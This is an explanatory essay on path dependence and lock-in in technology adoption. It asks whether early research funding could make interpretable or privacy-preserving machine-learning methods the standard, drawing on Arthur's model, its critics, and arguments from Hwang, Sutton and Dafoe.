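# Path dependence in the adoption of AI techniques: can early research investment lock in interpretable or privacy-preserving methods?

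## How an early lead can decide which technique wins

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events, and not only on the merits of the options. The idea comes from economics and economic history, where scholars use it to explain why a market sometimes settles on one technology and stays with it after a rival has begun to look better. The standard examples are the QWERTY keyboard and the light-water nuclear reactor. Cowan (1990) traces the reactor's dominance largely to the US Navy's early use of the design in submarines.

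The same thing could happen in machine learning, the branch of computing in which systems learn from data. A technique here means a way of building or training such a system, for example a model architecture or a training procedure. Some techniques make a system easier for people to understand, and others protect the privacy of the people whose data was used to build it. If an early lead can determine which techniques a field adopts, early research funding and open publication might together make these methods the standard. If performance, available hardware or the budgets of large companies determine adoption instead, early funding will have much less effect.

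### Interpretable and privacy-preserving methods

A model has built-in interpretability if it is designed so that people can follow how it reaches an output. Examples include short decision trees and points-based scores that a doctor can add up by hand. After-the-fact interpretability involves using tools to explain an existing opaque model, for instance by estimating how much each input contributed to a result or working out what particular parts of a neural network compute.

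Privacy-preserving methods limit what anyone can learn about the people in the data. Differential privacy puts a mathematical bound on how much any one person's record can change the result of training, usually by adding random noise. Federated learning leaves the data on phones or hospital servers and sends only model updates to a coordinator. Secure multi-party computation lets several organisations compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it.

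Developers often give up some accuracy, capability or computing power to obtain interpretability or privacy. The noise that differential privacy adds to hide individuals also blurs some of the useful signal. Calculating on encrypted data takes far more computing power than calculating on plain data. A model small enough to read may miss patterns that a larger one picks up. The amount developers give up varies by task and can shrink as people work on a method, which makes path dependence possible. The amount observed today depends partly on the method itself and partly on how much work it has received, and it is hard to tell the two apart from the outside.

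### Where increasing returns come from

A technique has increasing returns to adoption when it becomes more worthwhile to choose as more people adopt it. This can lead to lock-in, where adopters keep choosing one technique because each would lose more than it gained by switching alone. Much of that loss is switching cost, the skills, tools, hardware and time an adopter loses by changing techniques.

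Many technologies improve with use. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved quickly once designs had flown and engineers could apply what they learned to the next version. Hydroelectric power, by contrast, gets more expensive as it spreads, because the best dam sites are used first.

Shared tools can also strengthen an early lead. A railway gains more from a track gauge when connecting lines use the same one, as the EH.net article *Path Dependence* points out. In machine learning, the equivalents are software libraries, pretrained models, and answers to bug reports. These already exist for a popular architecture, but a researcher who picks an obscure one has to build much of this from scratch.

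Training people in a technique can also help lock it in. In Arthur's account of the typewriter, employers bought one keyboard, typists learned it and teachers taught it, each for good reasons of their own. Research fields have a version of this. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) argues that doctoral students spend years mastering a field's existing methods and then have strong reasons to stay with them even if something better exists. Reviewers with the same training are harder on radical alternatives than on small advances, and funders ask for preliminary results, which are easier to produce with an established approach. Mabrok reasons from case histories across several sciences, so the paper offers better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how strong it is.

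The last source is expectation. People choosing a standard care about what others will choose as well as what they have already chosen, and Arthur notes that the belief that a standard will prevail can make it prevail, even when the belief has very little basis.

### Arthur's model, step by step

W. Brian Arthur, an economist and engineer, turned these observations into a small mathematical model. IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued the model as a working paper in 1983, says a journal accepted it only after six years and 14 rewrites. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), became the standard reference on the subject.

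Two techniques, A and B, are available to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and half lean towards A and half towards B. Each takes whichever technique is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it for good. The structure of this example is Arthur's, but the numbers below are illustrative.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter who leans to A | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of B |
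| Adopter who leans to B | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of B |

At the start, everyone chooses the technique they lean towards. Someone who leans towards B would lose 2 units of value by taking A, but each adopter in A's lead reduces that loss by 0.1. When A leads by 20, the loss is zero, and if ties go to the leader, the next B-leaning adopter takes A. Everyone after that also takes A, whatever their leaning, because each adoption increases A's lead and therefore its advantage. A lead of 20 for B has the same effect in reverse. In general, the lead needed to lock in a technique is the strength of the contrary preference divided by the gain from each adoption (here 2 divided by 0.1).

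Between the two thresholds, A's lead rises by one when an A-leaning adopter arrives and falls by one when a B-leaning adopter arrives, and the two are equally likely. This is a random walk with absorbing barriers, which means that the random movement ends once the lead reaches either threshold. The lead will eventually reach one of them with probability one.

The odds are easy to work out. Write *p*(*d*) for the chance that A ends up with the market when its lead is *d*. One step later the lead is either *d* + 1 or *d* − 1, so *p*(*d*) must be the average of *p*(*d* + 1) and *p*(*d* − 1). Only a straight line has that property at every point. The line has to run from 0 at a lead of −20 to 1 at a lead of +20, which gives

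*p*(*d*) = (*d* + 20) / 40.

From an even start, each technique has a 50% chance. Now suppose a sponsor pays the first ten adopters to take A, whatever they would have preferred, and then withdraws. A then starts the open contest with a lead of 10, which raises its chance to 30/40, or 75%. B still takes the market in one case out of four. The contest is also long. By the standard formula for such walks, reaching a threshold takes an average of 400 further adopters from an even start and 300 from a lead of 10.

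The order in which the same forty people arrive can decide which technique wins. If the twenty who lean toward A come first, all forty take A, and if the twenty who lean toward B come first, all forty take B. If the two kinds alternate, each technique has twenty users and neither has won yet. The preferences are the same in every case, so an observer who knew them perfectly could not predict the winner without also knowing the order of arrival.

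After lock-in, small subsidies no longer change which technology people adopt. Suppose A is 120 adopters ahead. Someone who leans toward B now does better with A by 10 units, so a subsidy of 1 or 5 units for choosing B would not change anyone's choice. A subsidy of 11 would win over the B-leaning half of new adopters, and one of 15 would win over everyone. Arthur describes a government that wants to keep both technologies in use as being on a "razor-edge", because small subsidies fail to revive the losing technology and large ones drive out the current winner.

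An early push has a lasting effect on market share only when returns increase with adoption, so these results depend on the 0.1 being above zero. If it were zero, returns would be constant and each adopter would simply follow their own leaning. A sponsored lead of 10 would still be there, on average, after 1,000 adopters, but it would add only half a percentage point to that technique's market share, and after 10,000 adopters only a twentieth of a point. Each technique's share would approach half, whichever came first. With diminishing returns, the pull towards an even split would be stronger, because people would leave whichever technique got too far ahead.

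### How far the result stretches

The 75% figure also depends on having equal numbers of the two kinds of adopter. Arthur notes that if the numbers are unequal, the walk drifts towards the technology that more adopters prefer. The online appendix *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the formula for that case. Putting the same illustrative values into it shows how much a slight imbalance changes the figure.

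| A's lead when the open contest begins | A's chance if 50% of adopters lean to B | A's chance if 55% lean to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 10 | 75% | 13% |
| 15 | 87.5% | 37% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

If a small majority of adopters prefer B, their choices over hundreds of arrivals outweigh a head start for A that would have mattered a great deal had preferences been evenly split. A sponsor then has to support A until it has nearly reached the threshold. In the model, early support can therefore have a large or small effect, depending on how evenly adopters' preferences are split between the techniques.

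Lock-in also requires returns to keep rising until the benefits of adoption outweigh the differences in what adopters prefer. Arthur allows that the gains from learning may run out, in which case the market gradually behaves as if returns were constant and both technologies can survive. In the example, if a technique could gain at most 1.5 units in total from adoption, it could never overcome a contrary preference of 2, so B-leaning adopters would keep choosing B however widely A was adopted.

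Some of the other assumptions in Arthur's model fit machine learning only loosely. His adopters choose once and keep what they chose, whereas a research group or company can train its next model with a different technique. When switching is easy, early choices matter less than they do in Arthur's model. His adopters also know exactly what each technique is worth when they choose, but few people in a young field would claim to know that. However, his assumption that technologies are open to all, with no owner to set a price or promote them, fits rather well, because it is roughly true of methods published in conference papers.

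### When an early lead does harm

In the worked example, neither outcome can be called a mistake, because if A takes the whole market, people who prefer A gain exactly what people who prefer B lose, and the reverse is true if B does. The outcome can be bad only if the two techniques differ in how much they would improve. Arthur gives a numerical example with only one kind of adopter. The first adopter would get 10 from A and 4 from B, so they choose A, which gives everyone after them even more reason to choose it. B would have improved faster and overtaken A at thirty adopters, but nobody discovers this because whoever tried B first would get less than they would from A.

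In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis reproduce this example to attack the conclusion people draw from it. They think writers on path dependence conflate three claims of very different strength, and they illustrate these claims with the contest between the VHS and Beta home video formats.

Their first-degree path dependence is mere persistence. Suppose VHS and Beta were equally good, and a chance lead for VHS settled the matter. An arbitrary early event had a lasting effect, but nobody is worse off. Second-degree path dependence involves regret. Suppose Beta turned out later to have been the better format, in ways that nobody could have foreseen when people were buying their machines. The choice looks like a mistake in hindsight, and it may cost too much to reverse, yet people did as well as they could with what they knew. In third-degree path dependence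 the error was avoidable. A better path existed, someone knew or could have found out that it was better, some workable arrangement would have got people onto it, and they still ended up on the worse one. (Liebowitz and Margolis do not think VHS was in fact the inferior format. They use the supposition only to separate the claims.)

Only the third of these is a market failure, because a market fails only if a better result was within reach. When the options were equally good, there was no better result. When the relevant facts were unknown, a government or a committee of experts would have known no more than the buyers. By the same reasoning, Liebowitz and Margolis argue that staying put is efficient if organising a joint switch would cost more than the switch is worth.

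They also doubt that third-degree cases are common. If adopters in Arthur's example know that B will be better once enough people use it, and expect enough people to come, they can all choose B from the start and avoid the lock-in. Arthur draws nearly the opposite lesson, that rational expectations about later adopters can make lock-in worse. The two positions are less contradictory than they look, because adopters will expect others to choose the technique with the better future if everybody knows which one that is, but tend to expect them to choose whichever is ahead if nobody knows.

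Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that the owner of B, such as a patent holder, can pay early adopters and recover the money from later ones. With 100 adopters in prospect, they calculate that a sole owner of A could profitably spend up to 1,450 on these payments and a sole owner of B up to 2,090, so B should win the bidding. This is a good argument for video recorders but a weaker one for a training method that anyone may copy, because no one can collect the later gains and so no one has much reason to cover the early losses. A public funder or foundation could cover them instead, and the lack of a private incentive is part of the case for early research support. A very large company that expects to use a method across all its products might also cover the losses for its own benefit.

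To meet the standard set by the three degrees, one would have to show both that interpretable models lag behind because fewer people have worked on them and that somebody could have known, at the time, that more work would close the gap and be worth funding. Taken strictly, this test is hard for any neglected technique to pass, because the knowledge required comes from research, and the technique has received too little of it. Liebowitz and Margolis come close to conceding the point when they discuss a 1991 model by Robin Cowan, in which each trial of a technology both improves it and reveals how good it is. In that model, separate adopters experiment too little because the information mostly benefits other people. A planner who counted that benefit would try more options first, and Liebowitz and Margolis accept that lock-in caused by too little experimentation is, in principle, remediable.

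### Increasing returns without path dependence

*Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) shows that increasing returns and path dependence can each occur without the other. Page defines increasing returns as a benefit that grows as more people make a choice. Path dependence, in the sense that matters here, means that a different early history would have led to a different final result. So even when adoption encourages more adoption, early history may not have determined the winner.

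He makes the point with coloured balls in an urn. In one version, with brown and maroon balls, drawing either colour makes that colour more likely on the next draw, so both have increasing returns. But brown's returns are much stronger, so nearly every ball ends up brown regardless of the early draws. In another version, with four colours, drawing a red ball adds a maroon one and vice versa, and green and brown are paired in the same way. No colour makes itself more likely on the next draw, but either pair can come to dominate the urn, depending on the early draws. Complementary techniques could behave like this, each creating the conditions for the other.

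Page uses the early motor car as a historical example. Petrol, steam and electric cars all had increasing returns, and electric cars outsold petrol ones at first. But a driver could carry petrol in a can, while electricity supply hardly reached beyond the cities and most Americans lived in the country. Page thinks petrol would win almost every time if history were run again. Arthur had argued instead that petrol gained its decisive edge between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs happened to be better than the steam cars of the day, and that steam might have proved preferable with proper development. Both accept that there were increasing returns, but they disagree about whether the returns were roughly equal across the competing technologies. Petrol's continued improvement cannot settle this, because it is consistent with both accounts.

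For machine learning, this means that snowballing adoption does not by itself show that early funding could have changed which technique won, since the funding may have changed only the timing. Page distinguishes outcomes that depend on history from long-run equilibria that depend on history. A grant programme that brings a method into use five years sooner, or delays its rival by five years, affects outcomes but may not affect the long-run equilibrium.

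Page also finds that increasing returns contribute less to path dependence than people suppose, and that exclusion contributes more. If everyone were happy to own two typewriters with different keyboards, the popularity of one would not stop the other from spreading. History matters for keyboards because a person who has one machine gets little from a second, and because the spread of one layout lowers the value of learning another. Arthur includes this exclusion in his model by having each adopter choose one technology and keep it, and he says that technologies compete only if adopting one tends to displace the other.

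Only some of these methods compete with the dominant architecture in Arthur's sense. A model with built-in interpretability replaces an opaque model, so an early lead for either could last. After-the-fact interpretability tools are applied to a model that someone has already chosen, so they do not compete with the dominant architecture. Its dominance may even help them, because every improvement in the tools then applies to most of the models in use. Differential privacy is an intermediate case, since a developer can keep the same architecture but has to change the training procedure and accept the noise. Even methods that combine well can compete for resources. Page counts limited money, time and attention among the constraints that make history matter, and a laboratory that devotes two years and most of its computing budget to one approach cannot use them for another.

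## The case that early research funding can set the direction

In *Shaping the Terrain of AI Competition*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hwang (2020) proposes that governments steer machine learning by funding research that suits democracies, including work on interpretability and privacy. The proposal is part of the policy debate about competition with China, and is meant to help democracies keep up with authoritarian states in machine learning without giving up privacy or public consent.

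### Hwang's terrain strategy

Hwang thinks authoritarian states have an advantage for three reasons. They can collect training data more easily because few legal protections restrict it. They can deploy a system without the public's consent and improve it with the data it gathers. They also have a stronger motive to invest, since surveillance helps them stay in power. His main example is facial recognition. Chinese companies such as SenseTime obtained large collections of faces and the chance to test products at scale by working with their government, while American firms faced municipal bans and critical press coverage.

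Larger research budgets and tax breaks would not remove these advantages. Weakening privacy law would remove one of them, but it would sacrifice privacy that democracies want to protect. Hwang's "terrain strategy" is to fund methods that need less data, methods that a democratic public will accept, and methods that defeat surveillance. Interpretability and privacy matter to this strategy because people have good reason to oppose a system if they cannot see how it reaches its decisions or if they fear for their data, and in a democracy they can often stop it.

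All this assumes that outsiders can influence what the field works on. Hwang calls machine learning malleable, citing how much it changed during the 2010s. Researchers made progress on few-shot learning, which trains a system from a handful of examples. Many began studying adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. Free software such as TensorFlow and PyTorch gave ordinary engineers the tools to build machine learning systems. Hwang argues that progress on a problem depends partly on researchers deciding to work on it, so anyone who can influence that decision can influence how the field develops.

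He proposes that the state act as a "gap filler", funding work that companies neglect and leaving the rest to the market. He takes the idea from Vannevar Bush, whose 1945 report inspired the creation of the US National Science Foundation. The rule suits methods that need less data, because the largest companies own huge datasets and so have little reason to make data less important.

The argument works less well for interpretability and privacy. Hwang concedes that both already attract investment. Doctors had hesitated to use opaque systems that warn of problems such as kidney failure, and companies responded by investing in interpretability research. By his own rule, that is a reason for the state to hold back. He thinks coordination is missing, so he wants governments to set a common agenda, run public challenges and help produce training materials, as well as make grants. This is a weaker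 justification than outright neglect, but shared tools and training are among the main sources of increasing returns, so the money might still have a lasting effect.

Hwang also predicts that an early advance would spread through demand. Once buyers know that interpretable, fair and private systems are possible, they may come to expect them by default. Companies used to demanding customers would then have an advantage, and foreign rivals would have to invest in the same features to sell in those markets. Even countries with weak commitments to democratic values might prefer transparent systems, because such systems are easier to monitor. If he is right, adoption would reinforce itself, since each interpretable product would make it harder for competitors to sell opaque ones.

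However, he thinks this is most likely if researchers overcome the performance loss that has usually come with interpretability. Otherwise, some buyers will prefer an opaque system that works better. The prediction therefore depends on early research having already solved much of the problem.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Another argument for early funding comes from people worried about catastrophic risks. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) traces the term in the title to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom doubted that bans could reliably stop a technology with large commercial potential. He proposed instead influencing the order in which technologies are developed, by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

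Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed this idea into a proposal for research funders and regulators, with low-emission energy as their model. To use it, a funder must be able to anticipate what a technology will do and change when it arrives relative to other technologies. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible.

Sandbrink and colleagues describe several kinds of protective technology in their summary, *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*. A safety technology modifies a risky technology, a defensive technology reduces the risk without modifying the risky technology, and a substitute provides similar benefits with less risk. By these definitions, differentially private training would be a safety technology, a tool for inspecting a finished model would be a defensive technology, and a model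 with built-in interpretability would be a substitute.

In *Differential Technology Development*, co-author Sandberg writes that arriving first can matter because an early technology can attract investment, set the standard, and build up enough users to draw in others. It can also shape public attitudes and the regulations that later technologies must meet. He adds that safety features often achieve little when engineers add them late. His example is permissive action links, the devices meant to prevent misuse of nuclear weapons. The US military resented them, was slow to install them even after they became mandatory, and may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros.

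Sandberg's most encouraging case is solar power. It was uncompetitive at first, but people kept working on it, initially because they worried about running out of fossil fuels and later because of pollution and climate change. The price of a solar module fell by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped. Ten doublings at that rate would cut the price to about 11% of its starting level.

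Early spending has more effect on a curve like this because a small total takes fewer sales to double. An order for 1,000 modules lowers the price by 20% if the industry has shipped only 1,000 before, but by about 0.03% if it has shipped a million. It is unclear whether machine-learning techniques improve with use in a similar way. The curve also relates price to shipments, so it is better evidence for buying early products than for funding early research.

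Funders also need less agreement to start something than to stop it. Sandberg points out that holding back a risky technology requires restraint from everyone able to develop it, while a protective project needs only one willing sponsor. If ten funders judge independently, and each has a 20% chance of recognising and supporting a good method, the chance that at least one supports it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Someone is therefore likely to develop the method, but one sponsor may not be able to make it the standard if the others fund alternatives.

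### Timing without lock-in

Bostrom's technology completion conjecture is that, as long as research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could provide. Sandberg calls this "in a sense a denial of the path dependency of technology". If the conjecture is true, early funding seems to make little difference in the long run.

*Differential technological development*, an online introduction, quotes Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he argues that even if a technology is certain to arrive, it still matters when it arrives, who develops it and in what context, and that funding can change all of these. For example, a good tool for inspecting models would protect people for longer if it came early, even if someone else would eventually have produced it.

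The conjecture is also about whether a capability will exist, whereas lock-in is about which technique people use. A method could remain available in published papers and a few laboratories while nearly everyone uses something else. So even if every useful method will be invented, early funding could still determine which one becomes standard.

Nielsen supports favouring protective technologies but doubts that people can always identify them. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield looked defensive, yet many analysts thought it would make an American nuclear first strike more likely. Bostrom's own 2002 list of technologies worth promoting included surveillance and superintelligence, which many people now regard as dangers.

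Hwang supports interpretability partly because it would help democracies adopt machine learning faster, which is a drawback for anyone who thinks the technology is already spreading too quickly. Nielsen has argued that some AI safety work has plausibly sped up the development of superintelligence.

He is more confident about where markets will neglect safety. They do worse when harm is delayed, is hard to measure or falls on third parties, but they tend to provide safety when the danger to the customer is obvious and immediate. For example, after three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed within a year, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer planes.

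A hospital that buys an opaque diagnostic system can suffer directly from its mistakes, so it has some reason to demand explanations. The people whose records were used to train the system are usually not the buyers, and they may never find out that it has revealed something about them. Under Hwang's gap-filler rule, the case for public funding in medicine is therefore stronger for privacy than for interpretability.

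### Looking for lock-in in AI research

A historical case of lock-in would support early steering if a relatively small group of farsighted people could have changed the decision, and the decision had significant effects for decades. The best examples may be political, such as the writing of the US constitution or the Bretton Woods agreement on the international monetary system. Good examples are harder to find in AI research.

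One candidate is the programming language. Most machine learning uses Python, but a language with stricter checking, such as OCaml, would catch more mistakes before a program runs. Changing languages would have been much easier when the field was small. But it is hard to see who could have persuaded researchers to choose OCaml, and the choice probably has little effect on the safety of AI systems.

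Another candidate is the way researchers specify goals in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying to earn rewards. They have often written the reward function by hand, which is difficult when the goal is complicated. The system can instead imitate people, infer their goals from their behaviour, or learn from a reward model trained on their judgements. If libraries and textbooks had covered only handwritten rewards, researchers might have kept using them out of habit and to avoid the effort of learning another method.

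Any such lock-in would probably have been weak, because researchers would switch once a leading laboratory showed that another approach worked better. Something like this has happened with chatbots, which developers now routinely train using reward models based on human ratings. Python is hard to leave, but it may not matter much. Developers found it easier to change their reward method, which matters more. Neither example clearly supports the idea that an early decision can lock in an important safety property.

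### The argument in five premises

For early funding to make an interpretable or privacy-preserving method the lasting standard, five things have to be true:

1. Several techniques are viable, so people could reasonably adopt more than one of them.
2. Adoption has increasing returns.
3. Funders can move researchers towards the technique they prefer.
4. The desired property belongs to the technique, so anyone who adopts the technique also gets the interpretability or privacy.
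5. The lead outlasts the funding.

If only one technique is viable, an early grant to another can at most delay the viable one's adoption. Early funding can also fail when the alternatives are close, since in Arthur's model a small majority of adopters preferring the rival can cancel most of a head start. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much performance interpretable or privacy-preserving methods give up.

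Sandberg thinks academic research follows funding "perhaps too readily", which gives some support to the claim that funders can influence what researchers study. He also says that grants cannot achieve everything. How much grants have actually changed research is a separate empirical question. Even a successful grant programme might change what university researchers study without changing what company engineers put into their products.

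A technique's privacy or interpretability can depend on how it is used, so widespread adoption may not secure either property. Developers choose how strict a limit to set when they use differential privacy, and the method could become standard with a limit so loose that it protects almost nobody. A decision tree with thousands of branches is also hard to read. Nielsen makes a similar point about brain-computer interfaces, whose benefits may depend on who owns them, how secure they are and whether open-source versions exist. A funder may therefore have to promote particular settings and uses of a technique as well as the technique itself.

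The full argument depends on all five premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. The argument from timing does not depend on increasing returns or a lasting lead. It requires only a viable technique, funders who can move researchers, and a property that comes with the technique. Under the same illustrative assumptions, the chance that all three hold is about 51%. Its conclusion is also weaker, since the benefit may last only until the technology would have arrived anyway.

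### Keeping a lead in a field that changes quickly

Hwang shows that machine learning changed considerably within a decade, which is in tension with the idea of a lasting lead. If researchers can move that quickly into few-shot learning or adversarial examples, they may leave interpretability just as quickly when the grants end. When switching methods is easy, a funder can establish a new one more easily, but someone else can also displace it more easily. Difficulty in switching would protect established methods, which at present are usually opaque models.

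The best reply is that some parts of a field change faster than others. Hwang's examples are mostly research topics and tools. Researchers took up few-shot learning and adversarial examples while still working with neural networks, and TensorFlow and PyTorch made those networks easier to build. A funder could use this flexibility to get a method working, then build it into things that change more slowly, such as common software libraries, university courses and technical standards. Hwang's training materials and the buyer expectations he predicts could serve the same purpose. The method could then stay in use after the grants end.

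This makes the argument coherent but gives research funding a smaller role in it. Teachers, software maintainers, buyers and regulators would have to do much of the work to preserve the lead, and they may be unwilling to help if the method still performs much worse than the alternatives.

The reply is also stronger for additions to neural networks, such as private training or inspection tools, than for models with built-in interpretability, because the slow-changing software and courses already favour neural networks. Sandberg's conditions for a successful technological fix support this view, since he thinks research is most likely to solve a social problem when it improves an existing, standard technical core.

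Timing is also a problem. Sandberg takes the Collingridge dilemma to imply that the people affected by a technology are rarely aware of it when they could influence it most. Sandbrink and colleagues think their approach can sometimes still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. That seems more plausible for an addition to existing systems than for a substitute for them. But the nuclear locks show that a late addition may be nominally in place and provide little protection.

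## The case that the most competitive method wins anyway

Some people who would welcome safer AI doubt that anyone can steer the field towards it if the safer method performs worse. They think competition determines which techniques companies and governments use, so a weaker technique will lose any lead it gained from a sponsor once the funding ends. Not all of them expect today's methods to last, but they expect any lasting replacement to win because it works better.

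### The demand for a precedent

The sceptics object to one strategy for dealing with a technology that benefits its users but harms the public. The strategy is to develop a slightly less competitive replacement that works on a different principle and does the same job without the harm, rather than to reduce the original technology's harm, add safeguards or regulate it. The sceptics ask for a case in which people deliberately used this strategy and succeeded.

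Many apparent examples of early investment locking in a safer technology don't show this, because the safer product was also the better purchase. Plastic billiard balls were developed partly out of concern for elephants, but they were also far cheaper than the ivory ones they replaced. Chemists found explosives that rarely go off by accident, and armies had good reason to adopt them to protect their own ammunition stores. Solar power is a better example, although people dispute how much of its success came from deliberate policy.

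Researchers who spend years on a replacement that nobody adopts also lose time they could have spent on safeguards for the technology people do use. This objection applies mainly to models with built-in interpretability, because inspection tools and private training are closer to the safeguards that the sceptics recommend.

### Sutton's argument from computing power

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gives a reason to expect the same outcome in AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that general methods able to exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. The price of computing falls exponentially, but a research project is usually too short for the fall to matter much, so researchers work as if the amount available were fixed. Building in expert knowledge then looks like the best way to improve a system. It helps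 at first, but the gains level off, and systems that use the extra computing for search or learning overtake those built on expert knowledge.

He draws his evidence from four fields. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game. About twenty years later, search also beat approaches based on human understanding in Go, this time combined with learning from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes with neural networks that learn from data.

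These cases are striking, but Sutton selected them after the winners were known, and he does not count failed attempts to use more computing. Researchers in all four fields also judged systems mainly by task performance. The chess program, for example, did not have to explain its moves or protect personal data. The better approach could also take a long time to win. Sutton says that statistical methods came to dominate language processing "gradually over decades", which is long enough for a temporary lead to matter a good deal to people at the time.

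Funding the right idea too early can also fail. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* describes papers that had good ideas, such as training one model on several kinds of data, but too little data and computing power to make them work. Small adjustments to an established image-recognition architecture overtook them. A funder who had identified the right method might still have seen few results by the end of the grant.

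### What it implies for methods that restrict a model

Sutton does not discuss interpretability or privacy, and restricting a model is different from building knowledge into it. For example, a rule that limits how much any single record can affect training contains no theory of chess or language. But the restriction rules out some models that would otherwise perform best, so the relevance of his argument depends on how the resulting loss in performance changes as computing gets cheaper.

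Suppose the price of computing halves every two years and a restricted method always needs four times as much computing to match an unrestricted one. On the same budget, the restricted method is always four years behind, the time it takes the price to halve twice. If that multiple shrinks as systems get larger, the restricted method catches up. If its performance levels off, as Sutton says of methods built on human knowledge, it falls further behind every year and no budget can close the gap.

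The accuracy lost to differential privacy can shrink as datasets grow. To hide one person's contribution to an average, an analyst adds random noise in proportion to the most that one person could change the result. With a thousand times as many people, one person can change the average by a thousandth as much, so the analyst can add a thousandth of the noise and give the same protection. Training a neural network is much more complicated than taking an average, but here too a larger dataset can make it easier to hide an individual.

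A model that people can read is more likely to stop improving as computing power grows. More computing can help find the best decision tree with ten branches, but it does not help a doctor follow a tree with ten thousand. Sutton also thinks that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. If he is right, a model short enough to read will often leave out something useful. Tools that explain a model after it is trained avoid this problem because they do not restrict the model, though a simple explanation may still omit much of what the model does.

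### Dafoe on competition between companies and states

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, argues that competition drives the adoption of technology in general. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he accepted what historians have often said, that technology opens a door without forcing anyone through it, but added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through." Most groups can ignore a new technology at first, but if one group gains an advantage by using it, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

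Japan is a clear example of more competitive technology winning despite long resistance. Its rulers had limited foreign technology for centuries before Commodore Perry arrived with American steam warships in 1853. Japan could not match them and had to open itself to trade. Within fifteen years, the Meiji Restoration had begun a rapid effort to catch up.

Dafoe also warns that results can be far out of proportion to the effort put in, because other people respond to it. For example, if a grant persuades some companies to use a more expensive privacy-preserving method, their rivals can undercut them and take their customers. The share of people whose data is protected might then hardly change, even though the companies adopted the method as the funder intended. Dafoe wants people to look for places where their effort will have a lasting effect that competition won't cancel out.

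He thinks that people often exaggerate path dependence in technology. In his view, even heavy early investment in electric cars or wind power would probably have changed little, because the alternatives were more viable. He makes a similar point about neural networks. The main ideas for training them had little effect for a long time because computing was too expensive. Once it became cheap, any doctoral student could try them, so a long delay was also unlikely. On this account, a breakthrough is likely to happen within a certain period, and funding has limited power to make it happen earlier or later.

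Much of Dafoe's evidence consists of large trends, such as the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip and the recovery of Germany and Japan after the Second World War. These trends suggest that people will keep obtaining more computing power, but not which training technique they will use. Dafoe has argued in his academic work that detailed histories, which emphasise choice, and theories of technological determinism can both be right at different scales. A contest between two training methods is much smaller than the trends he uses to argue for determinism, so there may be more room for choice.

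He sees room to influence how people develop a technology, who develops it and what they use it for first. Some designs also have lasting effects. For example, a city built around cars is hard to make walkable because so much has already been spent on roads and houses. In AI, he has worked on tests for dangerous capabilities and on making systems better at cooperating, and he supports international governance because he thinks company policies will not be enough.

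### Whether more computing has made history matter less

One commenter on *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, a 2025 online post, estimates that the race towards AI agents is about 50% cultural or path-dependent. He argues that the leading laboratories acted on particular beliefs about how soon very capable AI would arrive, and that they might not have held those beliefs in a slightly different history. Another commenter replies that the race has looked much less path-dependent to him since companies greatly increased the computing power they use. He also doubts that anyone will accept a safer approach that keeps humans involved, because he thinks more than 99% of the value lies in full automation.

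Both numbers are personal guesses, and the two commenters are partly discussing different things. The first mostly explains why companies entered the race, while the second explains what they will do now. An accident of history could have started the race even if its later course depends mostly on performance.

Companies can quickly adopt a technique that improves performance and can be added to existing language models. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek published a competing model, R1, four months later, and other developers soon had their own. The rapid spread of this technique is weak evidence of how companies would treat one that reduced performance or required a new architecture.

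Automated research could make switching easier still. *Learning the Bitter Lesson at EconLog* (2026) quotes a reader who suggests that people may soon be much less directly involved in developing algorithms. If so, researchers' years of experience with a method would do less to protect it from being replaced. This would weaken early leads for every technique, including interpretable ones. But it could also make early research more useful, because an automated researcher could finish a promising method that people had left incomplete. The method would have to be published and understood, even if few people used it.

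### The profit in leaving a bad standard

Economists have another reason to doubt that people stay with an inferior technique for long. If everyone would gain by switching together, someone can make money by organising the switch. Liebowitz and Margolis use this reasoning to question whether typists would have kept a much worse keyboard.

Suppose 1,000 companies use an opaque method, and switching to an interpretable one costs each company 30. A company that switches alone gains only 10, because few tools and trained staff exist, so it doesn't switch. If all of them switch, each gains 50, for a net gain of 20. A software firm could build the tools, promise refunds if too few companies sign up, and charge each one 15. Each company would still be better off by 5, and the firm would collect 15,000, which is a profit if the tools and the organising cost less than that.

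The argument fails if most of the benefit goes to people outside the deal, as it often does with privacy. The table compares the two situations, using the same illustrative numbers.

| For each company, if all 1,000 switch | Company gets the whole benefit | People in the data get most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the company | 50 | 10 |
| Cost of switching | 30 | 30 |
| Company's net gain | 20 | −20 |
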